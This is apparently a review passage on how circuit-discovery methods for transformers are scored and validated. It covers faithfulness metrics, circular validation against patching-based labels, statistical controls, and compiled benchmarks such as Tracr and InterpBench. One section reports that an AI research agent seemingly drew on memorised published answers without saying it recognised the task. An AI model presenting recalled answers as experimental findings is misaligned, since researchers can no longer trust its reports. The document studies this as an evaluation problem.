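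A circuit can overlap well with the reference and still be unfaithful, because a list of nodes leaves out the connections that supply them with information. A head with no route from the clean input can only pass on corrupted information, but it still counts towards overlap. Hanna and colleagues traced much of EAP's failure on subject–verb agreement to one missing connection, from the input embeddings to the first MLP. EAP's circuits for that task remained completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. A similar omission might explain the IOI result, though the paper does not identify the cause. The reference IOI circuit contains no MLPs, so overlap with it could not show that one was missing.

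EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on all six tasks, and clearly more faithful on four. Faithfulness was higher by about 0.1 for small greater-than circuits and by at least 0.2 on the task of naming a capital's country. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used logit difference, while circuits built from actual patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG is the better method, but it did not rank all connections more accurately than EAP. Its ranking agreed more closely with activation patching only among roughly the top 50 connections, which matter most for a small circuit. Over all connections, EAP's ranking agreed more closely, so a score that weights every connection equally would have favoured EAP.

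Overlap between two circuits is also symmetric, while their faithfulness on each other's tasks can differ. Hanna and colleagues compared the capital–country circuit with one for hypernymy, the task of naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds". Their node overlap was 0.58. The hypernymy circuit was 61% faithful on the capital–country task, but the capital–country circuit was only 20% faithful on hypernymy, probably because the hypernymy circuit is much larger. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86 for nodes), but much of that correlation came from pairs with almost no overlap or a lot of it.

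### Faithfulness curves instead of labels

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller and colleagues, 2025) scores methods on ordinary language models without using reference circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring and reports the results of a competition based on MIB. The circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and each is tested only on tasks where its accuracy is at least 75%.

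For each model and task, a method supplies nine circuits containing from 0.1% to 50% of the connections. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything patched. Two measures then summarise how faithfulness changes with size k:

- The circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
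- The circuit–model distance, CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness. Zero is best.

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Suppose a method's circuits score 0.5 over half of the size range and 1.5 over the other half. Its CPR is 1, the same as for a method whose circuits match the model at every size, but its CMD is 0.5 instead of 0.

Three teams entered the circuit track, with eight methods between them. One team averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a mask-learning method. Another improved the selection of connections, as *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) explains. It recalculated the scores on resampled data, removed connections whose scores kept changing sign, and replaced the greedy choice with an optimisation over the whole circuit. The third team scored complete paths from input to output. On IOI, the results on a hidden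 test set were:

| Method | GPT-2 small, CMD | GPT-2 small, CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | – | 0.72 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Better selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
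| Path scores | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over the size range, the circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 small does. A method can raise its CPR by leaving out harmful heads such as 10.7 and 11.10, even though the published labels include them. Arad and colleagues therefore recommend CPR for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what hurts its performance. The same edge scores can produce a different circuit for each measure, because the usual practice is to keep the edges with the highest positive scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

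A less obvious weakness of CMD is that it weights all parts of the size range equally, so circuits with under 2% of the connections account for only a fiftieth of the total. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the connections, because larger ones are hard to interpret. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 2% and were perfect above that would have a CMD of about 0.02, as good as the best scores for GPT-2 small. Plotting the curve, or giving less weight to large circuits, would expose the failure.

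A circuit can also be faithful without reflecting anything the model learned. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained model, which destroyed its ability to do the task. They then used each method to search the shuffled model for a circuit that matched the original model's predictions. No method did nearly as well as on the trained model, but head importance scoring and subnetwork probing still made some progress when they used zero ablation. That suggests they can partly construct the behaviour they are supposed to find. MIB's two measures would not detect this. If the rival IOI circuits that share only 4% of their edges were equally faithful, the measures would not distinguish between them either.

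### Methods in 2026

Attribution methods are still the standard. Bayat Makou and colleagues, writing in June 2026, cite the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs as the best on average in MIB's original comparison. Much of the newer work keeps the same procedure but calculates the scores differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradients in MIB's two best attribution methods with a modified version called RelP, and reports that this works well for connections between heads and MLPs. The second-order correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies* also improved MIB scores overall in six tests on models other than Llama, except on IOI in Gemma-2 2B.

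No method scores best on every task and model. On the harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B had a CMD of 0.18 with plain EAP and 0.22 with EAP-IG, the reverse of what Hanna and colleagues' results would suggest. The selection method that did so well on IOI had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in the same model, compared with 0.09 for EAP. Multiple-choice tasks have only 50 hidden test questions, so small differences there mean little, but this one is large. The leading entries in Arad and colleagues' comparison also relied on resample ablation, and their order could change under zero or mean ablation.

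## Recognising and avoiding circular validation

When a discovery method returns the same heads as a published circuit, the agreement is good evidence for both only if the method and the labels could have gone wrong in different ways. Most published labels come from patching or ablation, and most discovery methods patch, ablate, or estimate what patching would do. If that kind of experiment misleads, the method and the labels can contain the same error, which will then count as a success in the comparison.

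### A worse method that scores higher

In an invented example, a model has twenty attention heads and uses five of them, A to E, for some task. Researchers label the heads by zeroing them one at a time. They miss E because a backup head takes over when E is zeroed. They also include F, which the model doesn't use for the task, because zeroing F removes a constant that later layers depend on. The published circuit is therefore A, B, C, D and F.

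Three methods each return five heads, and the score is the share of those heads that are on the list:

| Method | Heads returned | Score against the labels | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the ablation | A, B, C, D, F | 100% | 80% |
| Finds the heads the model uses | A, B, C, D, E | 80% | 100% |
| Makes two unrelated errors | B, C, D, E, G | 60% | 80% |

The method that copies the ablation ranks above the only correct method. It is no more accurate than the method in the last row, since each misses one head and wrongly adds another, but it scores 40 points higher only because its errors match those in the labels.

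Using more prompts would not fix this, because the backup head would take over on the new prompts too. The labels would become more repeatable but no more correct. A threshold-free score such as AUROC would not fix it either, because E would still count as a negative and F as a positive.

Nobody can fill in the last column for a trained model, but one can use a different experiment to examine the heads on which a method and the labels disagree, here E and F. Ablating E together with its backup would show that the model uses E. Mean-ablating F would keep its constant output and show that F is unnecessary.

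### How a comparison becomes circular

Agreement with labels can be circular for at least four reasons:

- The method approximates the intervention that produced the labels.
- The same prompts serve to find the circuit and to test it.
- Researchers chose cut-offs or other settings by looking at the labels.
- The method, or a model that judges its answers, already knows the published circuit.

The problem in the twenty-head example is copying the intervention. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) lists a version of this problem among the limitations of its own method, in which researchers validate a circuit with the same ablations used to discover it. Part of the method ablates each feature in a candidate circuit and drops any whose removal has little effect. The surviving circuit should pass a necessity test based on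 the same ablations, because the search has already removed whatever would fail. The method also uses a neural network to predict which parts of a model belong to a circuit. The network learns from labels made by exhaustive search in small models or by experts, so it can also learn the errors in those labels.

Measuring heads' effects on the same prompts used to choose them exaggerates those effects. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a task, and that the measured effects are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The largest measured effect will still average about 2.6, but the same head's expected effect on new prompts is zero. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which studies how a language model represents demographic identity, calls this the winner's curse and corrects for it when reporting the best of 1,089 locations in the model.

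Tuning the settings has a similar effect. If a method has an adjustable threshold, researchers can try many values and report the one that best matches the labels. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) illustrates how much this freedom can matter. The study used ablation to pick out important heads in a 31-billion-parameter model, then checked whether they also had high copying scores. Four of them ranked in the top 38 of 192 heads. The probability of this happening by chance was 0.0013, but it rose to 0.013 once the study allowed for a choice among three scores and three cut-offs. A fifth head picked out by ablation ranked 114th, and the study treats it as outside the scope of its prediction.

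Even a rule for breaking ties can create agreement. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared the top ten heads of an ordinary model with those of a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. With a fixed rule for choosing among heads with equal scores, the average overlap on one test set was 0.67, equivalent to sharing eight heads out of ten. The overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random, so part of the agreement came from the rule rather than the models.

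### AI agents that may already know the answer

Haklay and colleagues studied these problems in March 2026 with the AI agent that tried to reproduce six published circuit analyses. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and received 20 prompts for each task and the list of components whose roles it had to work out.

In each round, the agent looked at the latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could patch activations, inspect attention patterns, write its own prompts and use the logit lens, which converts a vector from the middle of the network into scores for the next token. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions.

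The six circuits differ in size and in how many groups the original researchers sorted the components into:

| Model | Task | Published groups | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 6 | 18 heads |
| GPT-2 small | Completing acronyms | 3 | 8 heads |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 2 | 8 heads and 4 MLPs |
| GPT-2 medium | Colours of objects | 3 | 27 heads |
| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 heads |
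| Llama-7B | Tracking which object is in which box | 4 | 64 heads |

As the judge, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published ones, which makes the test multiple choice. A random match would be right half the time for greater-than but only one time in seven for IOI in Pythia-160M, so scores on different tasks are not directly comparable.

The agent's answers were fairly close to the published ones but rarely matched them completely. A simpler system did about as well by giving Claude a fixed set of experimental results for each component and asking for a description in a single pass. Haklay and colleagues argue that the agent's ability to test its own hypotheses is an advantage that comparing final answers cannot measure. The similar performance could also mean that Claude needed little experimental evidence to give the expected answer.

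Some disagreements were due to problems with the published answer. Head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, for example, was labelled a previous token head, but it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of text samples. The label came from an IOI study, so the head may attend to the previous token more consistently on IOI prompts. A score based on agreement would still have penalised the agent, because its experiments had not consistently shown the pattern. In the box-tracking circuit, both AI systems also found heads that did not consistently fit their published role of fetching the right object.

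To test for memorisation, Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments. The answer printed in the paper names 16 of the 18 heads in the original list, excluding backup heads, and gives each the right function. It omits the two negative name movers, wrongly adds head 1.4, and lists 2.2 as both a previous token head and a duplicate token head. An agent that did no research could therefore score about 89% on this task. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

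The memorisation was hard to spot in normal use. Claude did not mention recognising the task, made mistakes, and mostly avoided the original paper's terms, though it did describe head 9.9 as having a "name mover" pattern. Claude could also guess a plausible mechanism for box tracking without appearing to remember the published one, so using an unfamiliar paper does not remove the problem if the answer is easy to guess.

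Haklay and colleagues then tried to separate memory from reasoning by adding noise. They mixed each experimental result with a randomly rearranged copy of itself:

(1 − α) · original + α · rearranged.

Scores hardly fell until α exceeded 0.7, and then fell substantially. The drop shows that memory alone does not explain the performance. The stability at lower noise levels is ambiguous, because Claude might have been relying on memory or might have recognised the real attention patterns despite the noise. Suppose a head always places 0.6 of its attention on "Mary". With α at 0.7, "Mary" still gets at least 0.18, while some other word may get 0.42. If that other word changes from prompt to prompt, the consistent attention to "Mary" is still noticeable.

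Another possible control is to shuffle the heads within each layer before giving the model to the agent. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't affect what the model does. Head 9.9 might become 9.4, so a remembered list of head numbers would be useless. Claude might still remember that an IOI circuit should contain name movers, so shuffling would test for memory of the labels but not of the general mechanism.

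### Swapping heads instead of matching answers

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the query and key matrices of two heads, which determine where the heads attend, and separately swap the value and output matrices, which determine what they write. The distance between the heads is

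d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between the model's predictions before and after the swap. They measured it on 40 prompts for each task.

A good grouping should put heads close to the others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this. If a head's average distance to its own group is a, and its average distance to the nearest other group is b, its score is (b − a) / max(a, b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means that the head is closer to another group. The averages were:

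| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Single pass, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, which is evidence that they reflect something about the model. But none scored above 0.21, so the heads within a group are far from interchangeable. Each AI system's best run scored 0.30 on acronyms, well above the published groups, though choosing the best of several runs favours the systems.

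The measure gives a correct group the same score whether its description is right or wrong. The agent also still receives the circuit's components in advance. Two heads that barely affect the output will look similar, whatever each does.

The measure is also not completely independent of the published labels, because part of the evidence for it is that groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published groups. The rank correlation was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small but only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia-160M. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that does not solve all the problems they found.

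### Labels that people found by patching

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, defends agreement with published circuits as evidence. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train an agent that removes connections from GPT-2 small. The reward favours small circuits that keep a target level of faithfulness,

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut,

where KL is the divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, and KL_cut is its value when every connection is patched. After training on versions of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion, the agent found circuits for seven other tasks with no further training. Earlier work had named components for six of these tasks, and the agent's circuits contained 42 of the 44.

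Khadka argues that recovering these components shows that the circuits capture the real mechanism, because people found the components without using the agent's reward. This reasonably answers one worry, that the agent might have found an artificial way to score well on faithfulness. The agent did not train on the published labels, and its faithfulness targets do not depend on them.

But the people who made the labels also used patching. Khadka writes in the background section that the earlier studies of IOI, greater-than and docstrings followed the workflow that ACDC later automated, patching components away and keeping those the behaviour needs. The agent also searches only among the 3,000 connections that EAP-IG ranks highest, and EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching. The labels are therefore independent of the reward, but both rely on patching. If a backup makes an important head look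 unimportant, both the researchers and the agent may miss it.

For IOI, Wang and colleagues also studied attention patterns and what each head copies, but they mainly used this evidence to work out the roles of heads that patching had already identified. The role descriptions are therefore more independent of patching than the membership labels are.

The recovery count is also weaker evidence than it looks. The agent's circuits for these six tasks contain between 480 and 1,175 connections. If a circuit counts as containing a head when at least one of its connections touches that head, then 480 connections drawn at random from the roughly 32,000 in GPT-2 small would include any given head more than 99% of the time. A random circuit would also recover nearly all the named heads. Khadka tested random circuits of the same size and found that their faithfulness was about zero, but did not report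 how many of the named components they contained.

Khadka has better evidence that the agent does more than follow the EAP-IG ranking. A circuit of the same size built from the highest-scoring connections would have left out between 30% and 50% of the connections the agent kept, and deleting those connections lowered faithfulness on nine of ten tasks. However, the agent learned to preserve faithfulness, and Khadka keeps the most faithful of sixteen attempts. If Khadka uses the same 20 prompt pairs to select the attempt and to calculate its final score, that score is probably somewhat too high.

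This kind of shared dependence is easier to spot if papers record where their evidence comes from. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that traces each claim to the experiments, assumptions and earlier claims behind it. For circuit labels, the system could show that a new method and its benchmark both rely on patching with the same corrupted prompts.

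### Fresh prompts and matched heads

The simplest remedy is to choose heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. For example, *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by how much more they attended to the right value than to distractors, then mean-ablated the top 32 on one set of prompts and selected eight. It tested these eight on 256 other prompts against control heads from the same layers with similar attention and output size. Matching output size matters because removing a larger output tends to disrupt the model more. Ablating the selected heads reduced the model's preference for the right answer much more than ablating the controls did, and zero ablation gave the same ordering.

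This result supports the eight heads as a group but provides little evidence about the other 776. The study never ablated 752 of those individually, because their attention did not rank high enough.

Held-out prompts protect against sampling noise, but not against an error that recurs on every prompt. When Huang split the copying prompts in half, the rankings of all 144 heads had a correlation of 0.974 between the halves. This stability is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the ablation is right. The faulty program that mixed up the heads zeroed the same numbers each time, so it would probably have given stable rankings too.

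The test is harder when the new prompts differ in more than their words. *Readable, Faithful, Used* chooses locations with three question templates and scores them on a fourth. Li and colleagues went further by choosing heads on sequences of symbols and testing them on ordinary language. They chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using only symbols and a yes-or-no question, then gave the model 16 short reports and asked which of two states had more support. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads chosen on the reports themselves.

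The heads affect more than the prompts used to select them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may not weigh evidence. Both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", so the heads might only help to write the answer.

Random heads used for comparison also need to be drawn carefully. Huang's five selected heads include three from layer 0, so each matched set had to contain three different heads from that layer, none of them among the five. Drawing each replacement separately could have picked the same head three times, and drawing from every head in the layer could have put selected heads in their own control group. Even when done well, this comparison only shows that the chosen heads matter more than arbitrary ones, so in the twenty-head example, the list with F in place of E would easily pass.

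### Repeating the selection step

Random heads are not a fair comparison if the selected heads are tested on the same prompts used to select them, because the selected heads were chosen for scoring best on those prompts. Researchers can correct for this by repeating the whole search on data with no real effect, for example after shuffling the prompt labels, and recording the best result each time. The real result should beat these, since they benefited from the same search.

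*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), a study of statistical methods for data that follow the same people over time, measured how often a test gives false positives when it ignores the search for the best model. With no real effect, the rate should be about 5%. Choosing the best of four models and then shuffling the labels for only that model gave a rate of 10%, and with eight models the rate was 24%. Repeating the choice after every shuffle lowered the rates to 3.3% and 4%. A search over the heads of a transformer has far more than eight candidates, so it could inflate the false positive rate more.

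Li and colleagues applied this test to circuit discovery. They shuffled which prompt in each pair counted as having more of a symbol, reran their entire head-selection procedure, and repeated this 99 times. The adjusted p-value for the real result was 0.01, the lowest that 99 repetitions can give. They could run the test only for the random symbol order, one of their four, because the other orders kept producing the same prompts. They also note that a low p-value does not mean the selected heads are the only ones that could explain the effect.

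What a test randomises determines what it can rule out. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studies directions in a model's activations rather than heads, uses two comparisons. A random direction with typical statistics shows whether almost any direction would change the output. A direction fitted to shuffled labels shows whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect. For circuits, the equivalents would be a random set of heads and a set found by running the full search on shuffled data. A result could pass one comparison and fail the other.

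Testing 99 shuffles means running the search 99 more times, which takes a lot of compute. Every run also uses the same intervention, so if zero ablation damages the model in a way that depends on the real labels, shuffling the labels will not reveal it.

### Watching the results come in

Researchers often look at results during an experiment and stop when the results seem clear enough, which makes chance findings more likely. If a test has a false-positive rate of 5%, checking five times at equal intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises the rate to about 14%.

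Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts statistical methods that allow for this. Instead of one confidence interval at the end, researchers compute a sequence of intervals that has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value at every step. One way to do this is to divide the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, with

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

for the nth. These add up to δ even if the experiment never ends. For a score between 0 and 1, the interval after n tests is the average plus or minus √(log(2/δ_n) / (2n)). With δ at 0.05 and 1,000 tests, that is about ±0.095, compared with ±0.043 if one had fixed the number of tests in advance. A more efficient version, which adapts to how much the scores vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

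Researchers also tend to look for failures once they have seen a few, which makes the plain average too pessimistic. Asiaee's method allows this search but gives less weight to the tests they oversample. Suppose one kind of intervention should make up 1% of the tests, and a researcher spends half of the experiment on it while drawing the other half as planned. That kind then makes up 50.5% of the tests, so each of its results gets a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02. The weighted average still estimates performance on the planned mix of tests, while the extra tests help expose rare failures.

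Asiaee applied the method to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and to small image classifiers, and found that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support. But the guarantee covers only the average score for the stated prompts and interventions. With enough tests, one could certify the circuit with F in place of E as highly faithful even though its labels are wrong.

### Finding heads one way and testing them another

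A stronger check uses one type of evidence to propose heads and another to test them. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) proposes groups of heads that tend to be focused at the same time, then tests them by ablating them.

Xu recorded the largest attention weight of every head at the position where the model gives its answer, for each of 2,000 prompts. A head counted as focused if this weight was above the head's own median. Xu then fitted a statistical model of which heads were focused together and divided the heads into groups. Finally, Xu compared the damage from ablating one group with the damage from ablating five random sets of heads of the same size.

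The selected groups passed the ablation test in two ordinary models of about a billion parameters, on both artificial sequences and natural text. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, the groups matched known types of head about three standard deviations better than chance. Yet ablating the selected group improved the model's predictions, which is evidence against the circuit that co-activation alone would have suggested.

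Some of the passes are less convincing. In OLMo 1B, ablating five heads in layer 0 raised the loss on artificial sequences by 1.85, against an average of 0.60 for random heads from that layer. But the intact model got only 1% of those sequences right, so it could hardly do the task. There were also only five control sets, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/6, even if none of them does as much damage as the chosen group.

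Xu's procedure also reintroduces some of the circularity it is meant to avoid. Xu chose the number of groups by comparing the groups with labels based on attention patterns, and used the same labels to help choose which group to ablate. Xu then ran the ablations on the same prompts that had produced the groups. The evidence is still better than a comparison between two patching methods, because attention weights and ablation damage can disagree, as they did in the mixture-of-experts model.

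Such disagreements can be hard to interpret. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) retrieved heads using features of their attention patterns and weights. The 30 retrieved heads included five of the seven that the study counts as published name movers for IOI, but in a patching test they had no clear advantage over random heads. The seven published heads restored only 11.7% of the lost logit difference, so the test could hardly separate good heads from bad. The study concludes that no small set of heads would restore much. That seems too strong, because Zhang and Nanda recovered the full difference after a name swap by restoring just the S-inhibition heads.

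Requiring heads to pass two kinds of test removes false members more reliably than it finds missing ones. In the twenty-head example, a search based on attention might propose E and leave out F. Testing the proposed heads by single ablation would keep F out but also reject E, because E's backup would still take over. Attention-based searches can also miss important heads. In two models, Xu found that heads associated with attending to the first token became important about 2 billion training tokens before that attention pattern appeared.

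Two methods with different names may not be independent. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) searched for sets of five heads in 18 combinations of model and task, and found a clearly selective set in 13. A second procedure, based on random masks, recovered the dominant head for maths in one model and the top head for digits in another, but not every set of five. When both procedures identify the same strong head, its label is fairly unlikely to be an artefact of either one, but both would still miss a head whose backup hides its effect. Researchers can count such misses directly only in a model whose circuit is known in advance.

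## Building transformers whose circuit is known

When researchers build a circuit into a model, the labels come from the algorithm they started with rather than from patching experiments, but the choice of ablation still matters.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns programs written in RASP into transformers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP variable holds one value for each token, much as the residual stream holds one vector for each token.

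RASP has two main kinds of operation. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, which is roughly what an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions each position reads from and averages a value over them, which is roughly what an attention head does.

This program computes the proportion of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
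prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input "x a c x", the values are:

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions averaged | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
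| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1–2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1–3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1–4 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. List the values that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are both limited.
3. Turn each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
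4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each comes after whatever it depends on.
5. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The residual stream for the program above has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including each token's identity and position, and the other two hold is_x and the final proportion. The MLP acts as a lookup table that writes a 1 into the is_x dimension wherever the token is "x". The head gives an attention score of 100 to every selected position and 0 to the others, so after the softmax it attends almost equally to the selected positions and hardly at all to the rest. At "c", it gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the first three positions and writes the resulting proportion, 1/3.

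The program needs an MLP before a head, but each layer runs its head before its MLP, so Tracr has to use two layers. The first layer's MLP and head 1.0 get the label "yes". Head 0.0 and the second layer's MLP do nothing and get "no".

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method. In a compiled model, every variable has its own dimensions, so a method might succeed by relying on a clean separation that trained models lack. RASP also cannot express a component that makes some next words slightly more likely and others slightly less, as most heads at the end of the IOI circuit do. A method might also fail on compiled models because it depends on a property that only trained models have.

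Tracr gives each operation one component, so a compiled model has no backup heads unless someone writes the redundancy into the program. A perfect score on such a model is therefore no evidence that a method can find a head whose backup hides its effect.

### One connection with two correct labels

Even in a compiled model, a label can depend on the ablation. Conmy and colleagues tested their search on the proportion program and counted the connection from the input to head 1.0 as part of the circuit. The head gets is_x from the MLP and uses the input only for each token's position, which it needs to identify earlier tokens.

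Miller and colleagues point out that this information is the same on every prompt. Resample ablation replaces what the connection carries with its value on another prompt. The information about the third position, for example, stays the same, so the output doesn't change and the connection counts as unnecessary.

Zero ablation removes all position information, so every token gets the same attention score and the head should average is_x over the whole sequence. With the start token included, "x a c x" has five positions, and the output would be 2/5 at each of them. The connection is clearly needed under this ablation.

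Both labels are correct, but each assumes a different definition of the task. Before labelling anything, a researcher has to decide whether the task includes keeping track of positions.

The labels that Conmy and colleagues used were correct for zero ablation, but in the comparison that Miller and colleagues re-examined, the search methods used or approximated resample ablation. With those labels, none of the three methods (ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring) fully recovered the circuit. All three recovered it perfectly when Miller and colleagues switched to the labels for resample ablation, so the methods' apparent weakness had come from a mismatch between the labels and the experiments. The same happened with a second compiled model, which reverses a sequence.

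They also changed subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to score connections instead of whole components, so the new labels may not explain all of the improvement in those two methods. The test is also easy, because only the input, one MLP, one head and the output matter in the proportion model.

Matching the ablations raises less concern about circular validation here because the program shows exactly what the connection carries. Anyone can check what each label measures.

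### Compression can change the algorithm

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained a single matrix that maps between the original stream and a smaller one. They trained this matrix to make the compressed model produce the right output and match the compiled model's output at every layer.

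For the proportion program, the residual stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss in performance. At 8 dimensions, the model mostly stored the variables it needed, such as is_x, in separate dimensions and discarded the tokens that don't affect the answer.

Compression worked less well for a program that sorts numbers. For each number, the program counts how many others are smaller and uses that count as the number's target position. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The compiled model has a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed one seems to store the target as a single number that is larger for later positions.

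The compressed model may still use the same heads for the same steps, so the labels may still be correct. But the reason for compiling the program was to read the labels directly from it, and after compression nobody can. Gupta and colleagues also note that compression does not change the model's structure, so components that were entirely zero are still there.

### Training a network to follow the program

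To build InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to follow the circuits of compiled ones. They built on interchange intervention training (Geiger and colleagues, 2022), which trains a model to pass an experiment normally used to check finished models.

The method needs a simple model H whose algorithm is known, here a Tracr model, and a network L to train. The researcher decides in advance which component of L should play the part of each variable V in H. Write Π(V) for that component, and write I(M, b, s, V) for the output of model M on input b when V is set to the value it has on another input s. Training minimises

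Σ Loss( I(H, b, s, V), I(L, b, s, Π(V)) )

over many pairs of inputs.

In the proportion program, let b be "a a c a", which has no "x", and let s be "x a c x". Setting is_x in the compiled model to its value on s makes the model output 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 on input b. The new network must give the same outputs on b when the experimenter replaces its first MLP's activation with the one from s. It can do this reliably only if that MLP encodes which tokens are "x" and later components use that information.

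However, this training never intervenes on the components that have no part in the algorithm, so they can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network with three nodes that should compute 3x + 2, where only one node belongs to the circuit. Suppose this node computes 3x + 2 and the other two add x and −x. Swapping the labelled node always gives the right result, because the other two cancel. But if x is 1 and only the output of the node that adds x is replaced with its value for x = 5, the network's output goes from 5 to 9. A careful discovery method would report that node as important, which would count as a mistake under the labels.

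Gupta and colleagues found this in practice. In networks trained with the original method, components outside the circuit often changed the answer when swapped. Their stricter version adds a second loss,

Σ Loss( y_b, I(L, b, s, U) ),

where U is a component with no part in the algorithm and y_b is the correct answer for b. The network now pays a penalty whenever swapping an unlabelled component changes the answer. A third loss rewards correct answers when nothing has been swapped.

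The strictness loss still allows an unlabelled component to add a constant, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Its first version also swapped only one unlabelled component at a time, so two unlabelled heads that can each do the same job would pass, because one still does the job when the other is swapped. To discourage such backups in later models, Gupta and colleagues selected each unlabelled component with 50% probability and swapped all the selected ones together.

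### The 86 models

InterpBench has 86 models. One does indirect object identification (IOI), and the other 85 implement RASP programs. For 26 of these, Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 write the programs from a few examples. The other 59 use programs from TracrBench, a collection that Thurnherr and Scheurer published in 2024 and also generated with language models. The programs' tasks include reversing a sequence, flagging spam keywords, removing repeated tokens and checking whether a number is prime.

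Each layer of the trained model has up to four heads, while a layer of a Tracr model usually has one or two. Gupta and colleagues assigned each head of the Tracr model to a random head in the same layer of the trained model, and labelled the remaining heads "no", meaning not in the circuit. They trained the 16 models used in their main evaluation until every swap on the validation data gave the intended answer, whether or not the swapped component was in the circuit.

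The IOI model has six layers with four heads each and follows a three-step circuit, much simpler than the one Wang and colleagues described. Each step corresponds to an entire layer, so the labels do not distinguish between heads in the same layer.

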